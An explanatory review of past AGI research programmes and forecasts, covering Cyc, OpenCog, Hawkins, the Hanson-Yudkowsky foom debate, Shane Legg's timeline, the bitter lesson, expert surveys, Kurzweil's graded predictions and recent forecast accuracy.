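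By 2022, Cyc's knowledge base contained 30 million assertions, after about $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers thought it was ready for commercial use, and companies paid for it. But Cyc never learned by itself from ordinary text.

It is less clear whether Lenat's theory got a proper test. A press report from 1991 put the break-even point at 10 million facts, and Cyc has since reached three times that number. But around 1990 Lenat's team also estimated that a million assertions made up 0.1% of common sense, and that priming the pump would take 10% to 50%. By that estimate Cyc has only reached 3%, and a defender can say that it never had enough knowledge to test the theory. But this defence implies that the project needed far more labour than planned.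 At 2,000 person-years for 30 million assertions, entering 10% to 50% of common sense would take about 7,000 to 33,000 person-years, while the original plan allowed 150 for the typing.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argued more modestly that a trustworthy AI should combine language models with Cyc, because language models produce plausible text that may be wrong, while Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each fact came from. This has partly held up in mathematics, where AI models now write proofs that a formal program checks line by line. But the checker relies on a small set of logical rules and axioms and doesn't need the millions of hand-entered everyday facts that Cyc contains.

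### OpenCog

Goertzel thought no single method would be enough, so his company Novamente combined several in one system, part of which became the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. In a 2007 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, he answered both Kurzweil and the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that Kurzweil hadn't proved his case. Goertzel agreed there was no proof, but still thought near-term AGI was plausible. He also thought that designing a mind directly and teaching it in a simulated world would be quicker than scanning brains.

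OpenCog kept its knowledge in one large network of nodes and links, each with a probability attached. One module did the reasoning. If it knew how often A's were B's and how often B's were C's, it could estimate how often A's were C's:

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B).

Suppose that 90% of parrots in a virtual world are pets, and that 80% of pets and 24% of other creatures are friendly. The estimated share of parrots that are friendly is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.24, or about 74%. This assumes that being a parrot affects friendliness only through being a pet.

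A large network allows too many such steps to try them all. A second module therefore steered the search towards nodes that had recently been useful, and a third evolved small programs that picked out patterns in data. Goertzel hoped for "cognitive synergy", in which each method would narrow down possibilities that were too numerous for the others to handle alone.

In 2006 Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had seven years left, with the caveat that the ten years had assumed a real effort. He asked the audience for money and C++ programmers. Much of the 2009 talk was about ambiguity in language, with examples from the virtual world Second Life. The reporter complained that AI had been stuck on this problem since the beginning.

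The project went on to produce virtual pets, tools for analysing biological data and some of the software behind the robot Sophia. None of these came near general ability by 2016. Goertzel could say that nobody had made the effort his forecast required, and OpenCog never had much money. But a forecast with that condition is very hard to prove wrong. Cyc was funded for decades and also fell short, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming a lack of money.

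The argument for synergy was also incomplete. Even if a mind needs memory, reasoning, attention and learning, it doesn't follow that programs for each will help one another once they share a network. Scaling laws later let researchers predict how language models would improve with size, but Goertzel had no comparable measurement for his system. However, most of the experts surveyed in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) shared his preference for an integrated design over any single technique.

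*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents a successor to OpenCog and predicts that designs centred on language models won't reach human-level AGI. That prediction remains open, partly because people disagree about what counts as human-level. Today's agents do combine parts, such as a search engine, a code runner and stored notes, but their roles are far from equal, because one trained network handles most of each task and controls when to use the others.

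### Hawkins and the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the whole cortex runs one basic procedure, storing sequences and constantly predicting what comes next. He used this to explain why people hardly notice a familiar staircase until a step is missing. He founded the company Numenta in 2005.

Numenta's first networks had several levels. Each level learned the common sequences in its input and passed a single label for each one upwards, so that notes became phrases and phrases became a tune. Later versions represented every input by switching on about 40 of 2,048 units. That allows some 10⁸⁴ different patterns, and two patterns picked at random share on average only

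40 × 40 / 2,048 ≈ 0.8 units.

The network could therefore recognise a pattern even with a good many of its units wrong.

This approach was elegant, but it didn't become the dominant one in AI. Numenta found uses for it in spotting odd behaviour in data streams, such as server readings, while deep networks won the contests in vision and speech. Shane Legg recommended the book in 2009 as a fun read for beginners, but said there wasn't "anything very original" in it.

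Hawkins deserves credit for emphasizing prediction. Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, and they have learned far more that way than most people expected. But he was wrong to believe that the rest of the design had to follow the cortex. Language models use backpropagation, which Hawkins avoided because he didn't think the brain worked that way.

### A few insights or a mass of content

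The best argument over designs was between two people who both took AGI seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. Robin Hanson, an economist who favoured brain emulation, ran the blog where they argued in late 2008. They met in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

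Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom" to mean one AI improving itself until, within weeks or hours, it far outstripped everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this likely because he expected intelligence to depend on a small number of deep insights, "about ten" by one guess. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, and that most of a mind's power comes from everything it has learned.

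*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, searches the collection for claims that later events could test. It compares the two men by whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened. The table follows its comparison, with the last column updated.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | No | Yes, with doubts by 2011 | No |
| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
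| How much would computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | A great deal, and so did algorithms |
| Would AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Unlikely | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | A good design could skip much of it | Yes | Language models start from it, but the best Go programs don't |

The essay judges Hanson's predictions slightly better. Several of its readers disagreed, and one thought that predictions people still argue about this much afterwards were closer to astrology than forecasting.

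On Cyc, Yudkowsky suggested a test. Replace every English name in the database with a random string and see what is left. Cyc's deductions would run as before, but anyone reading them would notice how little the links between the strings amounted to. A chess program would lose nothing. (Nor would a language model if the swap came before training, since it receives words as arbitrary numbers anyway and has to work out the relations among them.)

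Hanson replied that a program able to use Cyc should arrive well before one able to use ordinary human writing. A reader asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is what language models later did. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. GPT-3 fell short of human level, but it made the idea look much more plausible.

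Yet language models also support Hanson's main point, because they are useful for having absorbed an enormous amount of what people know. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in 2017 without seeing any human games. Hanson answered that narrow tools had never needed much content, and for several years no general system learned the way AlphaGo Zero had. Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to take models beyond the text they learned from. This gives Yudkowsky's view some renewed support, although the models are still trained on a vast amount of human writing first.

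Computing power is the clearest point against Yudkowsky. He expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", and roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind as smart as a person's. A $1,000 machine from 2008 would have needed about 20,000 years to train GPT-3. His readers would have been badly prepared for what AI companies did, though he may still be right about what is possible, since a much better algorithm may exist. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously", which is a good description of what happened in 2012.

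The number of insights is harder to settle. Training on graphics chips, the transformer, pretraining on general text, learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable problems make five, well within Yudkowsky's ten. But OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. One reader of the essay thought the difference was mostly more computing plus the engineering to use it. People can count almost any history of technology as a few big insights or many small ones, so neither man should get much credit here.

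### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks was about safety. He thought nobody could see inside a trained network well enough to trust it with great power, and he wanted a system whose mathematics its builders understood from the start. He never denied that neural networks could work, but in 2008 he complained that people kept presenting them as a fresh alternative to logical AI decades after their invention. He also thought it was a poor argument to say a network must become intelligent because it resembles a brain, when its designer doesn't know which features of the brain matter.

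The objection about safety has held up. Researchers can now identify some of what goes on inside a network, but they can't check its goals the way an engineer checks a bridge. He was wrong about how soon such networks would become powerful, and has since admitted it. He has been less willing to give up his view of computing power. In a later discussion, he attributed the huge training runs to the researchers' limits rather than to any basic fact about computer science. That explanation could be true, but no past result could count against it.

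Almost everyone shared his mistake about timing. gwern recalls that in 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a great enthusiast for the field, had little better to show than a win in a contest on handwritten digits. A reader objected that Geoffrey Hinton had given a striking talk at Google in 2007. Hinton's network compressed each image of a digit into a few dozen units and learned to reconstruct the image from them, so it could learn from any number of unlabelled images. An informed observer could have seen promise in this work, but would have had to interpret it generously to see AGI in it.

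### Shane Legg's forecast

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, Shane Legg wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does". He now gave a probability distribution for the date, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036.

His first evidence was the growth in computing power. He plotted the speeds of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years and extended the line to 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The first machine to pass that mark on the standard test did so in 2022, so his projection was nearly right. He concluded, less soundly, that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was algorithms. IBM was then building a machine of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.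 At full speed, it could have trained GPT-3 in about six months but would have needed around 1,600 years to train GPT-6 Astra.

His second support was neuroscience, which he had been studying in London. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI, and the part that impressed him most was reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a learner adjusts its expectations by the error

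δ = r + V(now) − V(a moment ago),

where r is the reward it has just received and V is the reward it still expects to come. If a bell always comes before a sip of juice, the surprise moves from the juice to the bell, and certain brain cells that release dopamine behave in much this way. People had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He took the brain's use of it as a hint that they were wrong.

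In 2023, gwern judged that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been right for only half of his reasons. Computing power grew as Legg expected, but most of the brain-inspired research at DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010, led to nothing in particular, and the transformer draws very little on neuroscience. OpenAI developed large language models first, using a much simpler approach.

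This criticism is fair about DeepMind but a little harsh on the 2009 post. Legg wrote there that neuroscientists studying the cortex "aren't going to be of much use to AGI efforts" for at least five years. He looked to machine learning for that part of the design, and guessed that within ten years it would produce powerful models that could learn and generate sequences at many levels. GPT-2, which learned to generate text, appeared ten years later, in 2019. Reinforcement learning has also become central to the leading models since gwern's comment, though developers could have learned about it from a textbook without knowing about dopamine.

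At the end of 2011 Legg kept the same dates and added a shorter-term prediction: within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these, but no single network did them all. Legg was a few years early, as DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text and a robot arm with one set of weights, came in 2022.

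His main forecast needs more care than people usually give it. He said in 2011 that it was log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. For that curve, the date with even odds on either side comes from the peak and the average. Counting in years from the end of 2011,

median = (peak × average²)^(1/3) = (13 × 16²)^(1/3) ≈ 15 years.

Legg gave about a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. People who think AGI is already here and people who think it is a few years off can both call the forecast a success. It did much better than forecasts of 2100, but it was not a prediction of a specific year.

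Legg's forecast may have been lucky, since with enough forecasters, someone's date was bound to look good. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2009 post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when other capable people, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends with AGI in mind, and that the ones he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. In Legg's favour, he published his reasons, repeated the forecast for years and named the kind of method that would work.

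Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. He sees a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

### The bitter lesson

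Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the reinforcement learning textbook that Legg recommended to his readers, gave a general explanation of why designed systems fall behind in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computing overtook these programs. He named two such methods, search and learning.

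An invented example shows why the lesson took so long to learn. Suppose a hand-designed program scores 60 on some test and gains 2 points with every tenfold increase in computing, while a general learning method scores only 20 but gains 10. The gap of 40 points shrinks by 8 with each increase, so the learning method needs 100,000 times as much computing to catch up. If computing grows only because chips deliver twice as much per dollar every two years, that takes 33 years, which is most of a career. If companies also spend more and computing grows fivefold a year, it takes about seven. gwern blamed this delay for the long neglect of neural networks, and calls the early advantage of built-in knowledge the "sweet shortcut".

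Cyc fits the lesson very well. It depended on human labour, which stayed at about $100,000 per person-year while the price of computing fell steeply. OpenCog fits fairly well too, because so much of it consisted of people's ideas about how thinking divides into parts.

The best objection to Sutton's lesson is that language models still depend on human knowledge. They contain far more of it than Cyc did, and they got it from text that people wrote over centuries. Lenat was right that a general AI would need a vast stock of common sense, but he made the mistake of having experts translate it into logic by hand. Sutton has accepted something like this objection. In 2025 he suggested that language models may rely too heavily on human knowledge, and that systems which learn from their own experience will overtake them. If he is right, the success of language models so far is a poor example of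 his lesson.

The bitter lesson also looks more useful in hindsight than it was at the time. Someone who had accepted it in 2005 would have known to avoid Cyc, but would still have had to choose between neural networks, evolved programs and Hawkins's model of the cortex, all of which let the machine do the learning. Thomas Ray's evolving programs were about as general as a method can be, and more computing didn't make them succeed.

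## Evidence from surveys, forecasts and wagers

Legg's forecast was one person's opinion. Several researchers surveyed experts more broadly, mostly with questionnaires at conferences. Others collected old predictions and graded them, and two men bet money on a date.

### Asking for a date

In February 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), brought leading researchers together to discuss the long-term future of AI. The panel, the most eminent group of the period, gave no date for general AI. Its summary reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion or a coming singularity, and called for research on keeping complex systems predictable. Nobody polled the members, so the panel is evidence only of the general mood among the field's leaders.

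A month later Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who wanted to build general AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AI that could do a third-grade pupil's school work by 2030, pass a Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality science by 2045. AI Impacts warns in its *AGI-09 Survey* that people mean different things by "Turing test". When respondents asked about the test, the organisers told them to imagine an hour of conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes using tricks.

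*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken at an Oxford conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They also asked how likely Watson was to win *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did. The median estimate was 64.5%.

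Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran the largest survey of the period, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups and got 170 responses. They avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level", which they thought would put some people off, and asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

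| Who answered | Answers (response rate) | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 (unknown) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 (virtually all cognitive tasks) | 35 (about 41%) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom (most professions): philosophy of AI conference | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
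| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four of their groups | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These dates are all medians, and individual answers varied widely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average date for a 50% chance was 2081, forty years after the median, because a few people gave very late dates. That average excludes the 4% who said the chance would never reach 50%.

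### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 is also the median for the people from the AGI conferences. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, because its members replied at a much higher rate. Averaging the four groups' medians, so that each group counts equally, gives 2047.

Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in the survey. He told the organisers that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". If other sceptics also stayed away, the forecast dates would be too early. Müller and Bostrom checked for this by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then answered. Those three didn't expect later dates than everyone else, which is weak evidence that the other 25 wouldn't have either.

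Answers could vary widely depending on who was asked. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 respondents said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. A year later, the futurist Bruce Klein ran an online poll that drew 888 responses, and most expected AI to surpass human intelligence within fifty years.

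It isn't obvious whose forecasts to trust. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out that people who work on AGI know the most about the problem, but probably chose to work on it because they were already optimistic. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

Starting in 2012, Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, instead of asking them for forecasts. This was sensible, since experts know more about their field's past than its future. About half answered between 5% and 10% of the way. At 10% every twenty years, getting all the way to human ability would take 200 years. But that calculation assumes a steady pace, and it would have been a very poor guide to the next fourteen years.

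### Good dates and poor reasons

By the end of 2026, the surveys of 2009 to 2013 look reasonable on dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most professions by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the probability rises evenly between those years, they gave about 19% by the end of 2026. That forecast is compatible with AI still being unable to do most professions, and it would also remain reasonable if AI were soon judged able to. The "never" answers given in 2006 look much less reasonable.

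The respondents were worse at predicting how AI would advance. Müller and Bostrom let them select any number of research approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Large language models depend on the last three, each of which fewer than half of the respondents selected. The groups also differed over whole brain emulation, which got 46% at the AGI conferences and 0% from the most cited authors.

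The AGI-09 respondents were less accurate about the effect of funding. Baum and colleagues asked them to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research (a typo turned this into $1 billion on some forms), and their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and some expected that so much money would slow progress by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues reasonably took these answers as sincere, since the respondents stood to get the money. The respondents seem to have pictured it going to researchers, but most of the money that later mattered was spent on chips.

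### Always twenty years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied dates that people had chosen to publish, whereas survey respondents may never have thought about a date before being asked. Their 2012 paper used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. If a source reported several experts' predictions, he used the median. He had to interpret vague phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline. He used dates predicted for partial or superhuman AI without adjusting them.

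Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) report in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. Expert predictions also resembled those of non-experts. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Armstrong and his colleagues found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They concluded that such dates contain little useful information.

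The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that instead recorded whether each prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil appeared nine times but was counted as an expert in only three of them. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, AGI researchers expected human-level AI about five to sixty years sooner than other AI researchers did.

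Even without the mistake, the comparison couldn't have shown that experts were no better than anyone else, because two groups can disagree among themselves by the same amount while one is much closer to the truth.

The 15-to-25-year pattern has held up, but it may reflect who publishes predictions more than what experts believe. A date twenty years off is near enough to be exciting but far enough away to be safe, while people with later dates in mind have less reason to write an article. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, their median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts notes that this was further off than the medians of recent surveys. If people had said "about twenty years" every year since 1950, they would have been wrong for decades and then possibly right. The pattern is a good reason to give little weight to a date offered without supporting reasons, but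 it can't show that any particular date is wrong.

### Dreyfus graded, with hindsight and without

Armstrong and colleagues also studied five famous predictions in detail and tried to judge each by what people knew when it appeared. Their most uncomfortable result came from comparing Dreyfus's 1965 paper with the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI.

The Dartmouth organisers were experts whose plan divided the problem sensibly, mentioned many of the difficulties and built on earlier successes. They hoped for significant progress in a single summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts, which was far too optimistic. Dreyfus was an outsider with no training in AI who insulted the field. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and often for the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of human language. Armstrong and colleagues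 called this "astoundingly prescient", but thought a reasonable reader in 1965 would still have trusted the experts.

They also found that Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit, since by 2014 computers could win at chess and *Jeopardy!* and produce understandable translations.

They also derived a prediction from Searle's thought experiment, which was hard to do because the experiment assumes perfect performance. If only brain-like material can understand, then a team building with such material should find it easier to pass the Turing test than a team programming ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this prediction. GPT-4.5, running on ordinary digital chips, has since passed a version of the test.

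Armstrong and colleagues drew on research on expert judgment to explain the poor record of dates. Experts do well when a task repeats, splits into parts and gives quick feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day whether they were right. AGI had never arrived, so nobody could practise predicting it. Armstrong and colleagues also separated problems that yield to steady work from those that need a new idea, which are much harder to put a date on. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they questioned how anyone could predict when it would be solved.

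### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil is easier to grade because he made many predictions for specific years. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and his colleagues split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers randomly ordered lists to mark. The volunteers could count a statement as true if it came true by 2011.

| Mark | Share of 531 assessments |
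|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues considered it impressive that 42% of the statements were rated true or weakly true, since many were specific. One was that people would use idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A separate group of online volunteers judged the statements more harshly, rating 57% false or weakly false, but they hadn't worked from randomised lists.

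Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 (94%) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another. The gap between these scores and the volunteers' is the most damaging part of the exercise, because a forecaster who can't see his mistakes won't learn from them. Armstrong and colleagues advised paying more attention to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his personal judgment. danluu is more critical in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalling a 2022 review that found futurists, including Kurzweil, generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning.

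Armstrong organised a similar exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and the results were much worse. Volunteers judged more than half of the predictions false. Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 displays built into glasses and contact lenses would be routine, and a $1,000 computer would match the brain.

Some predictions that missed their dates look more accurate a few years later. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would mostly deal with computers through ordinary conversation, and would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers. That was mostly false in 2019 but is a fair description of 2025. Scored strictly, the prediction was wrong because he gave a date, but someone who had planned for it would have been better prepared than someone who had dismissed it.

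### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life. He thought a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or even win *Jeopardy!*, but he did not expect one to have real imagination.

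They agreed on a much harder test than most. Three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, one machine and three people. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine has to rank at least as high as two of the three people.

GPT-4.5's success in San Diego doesn't meet these terms. The judges there had five minutes to talk to a person and a machine, and the researchers had told the model to adopt a particular character. Two hours with a determined judge gives a model far more chances to reveal that it's a machine. It also has to hide any mental superiority, and for this reason one AGI-09 respondent thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test.

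Kurzweil wins the bet as soon as a machine passes the test under the agreed rules, and Kapor wins if none has by the end of 2029. Kapor could still win, but his reasons have held up poorly. Machines without bodies now write convincingly about having a body, and have done original mathematics. If a machine fails because it knows too much or types too neatly, that would hardly show that it lacked imagination.

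### "The Singularity Is Far"

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, answered Kurzweil in a September 2008 blog post called "The Singularity Is Far". He accepted that superintelligent AI and uploaded minds were compatible with physics and that both might exist within a century. But he thought they were less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and climate change. He also thought progress had slowed in areas such as transport and energy.

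He also doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He thought humans had already crossed a threshold, since they can in principle follow any computation step by step, given enough time and paper.

This post is hard to grade because "less likely than commonly supposed" gives no probability, and a century is a long time. It would have misled a student choosing a field in 2008. Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, and has since said that he hadn't foreseen how far neural networks would get with more computing power, and that Kurzweil's argument, which he once found naive, has held up much better than he expected.

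### How later surveys moved

From 2016 the surveys got larger and polled authors at the main machine-learning conferences instead of people at AGI conferences. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. Researchers have since repeated the survey with nearly the same wording.

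| Survey | Answers | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 |

The date researchers forecast hardly moved in six years, then jumped 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT came out. They seem to have reacted to what they saw instead of anticipating it. Response rates were only 15% to 21%.

Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In 2023 their median answer was 2116. This should be close to the date for tasks, since occupations are made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the 2016 wording, as quoted by AI Impacts, included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". More likely,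 respondents had no settled view, so the wording of the question shifted the median by almost seventy years.

The result also depends on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgment.

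The surveys were more accurate on particular tasks. In 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay in late 2022. These were good forecasts given that nobody had built a transformer when the researchers answered, though their dates were a little late.

AI researchers did badly at forecasting progress in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November, about 28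 years before the researchers' median date.

Expert forecasts still differ by decades. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that in June 2026 the LEAP forecasting panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Five months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

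### Forecasting one year ahead

Short-term forecasts are more useful for judging forecasters, because the outcomes are known while people still remember their reasoning. In a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were fairly junior and worked in or around AI. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

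| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
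| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting figures make some of these forecasts look better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to about 72%, so many forecasters knew that scores had begun to jump. The forecasts were still good for a year of very fast change. Forecasters overestimated progress at fixing bugs, underestimated progress at hacking and greatly underestimated revenue. They also expected the public to worry more than it did.

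People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Even excellent predictions of next year's benchmarks therefore don't show that a person is right about when AGI will come. The two groups may expect similar scores but disagree about how much progress toward AGI those scores represent.

### Mostly too slow

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published a much wider comparison in October 2026, covering 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

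Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group had been right about this test months before Todd's prediction, so some people did anticipate the progress.

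Todd blames part of the error on reading percentages the wrong way. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the number of problems solved, just as a rise from 10% to 20% does. Suppose the odds that a model solves a problem, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, triple every six months from a start of 2%. Its scores would then be

2% → 6% → 16% → 36% → 62% → 83%.

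After a year the score has risen by 14 points. A forecaster who expects another 14-point rise in the second year will predict 30%, but the actual score will be 62%. Scores flatten out again near the top, so the same forecaster may later overestimate them.

Todd chose the forecasts to compare, and most of them concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

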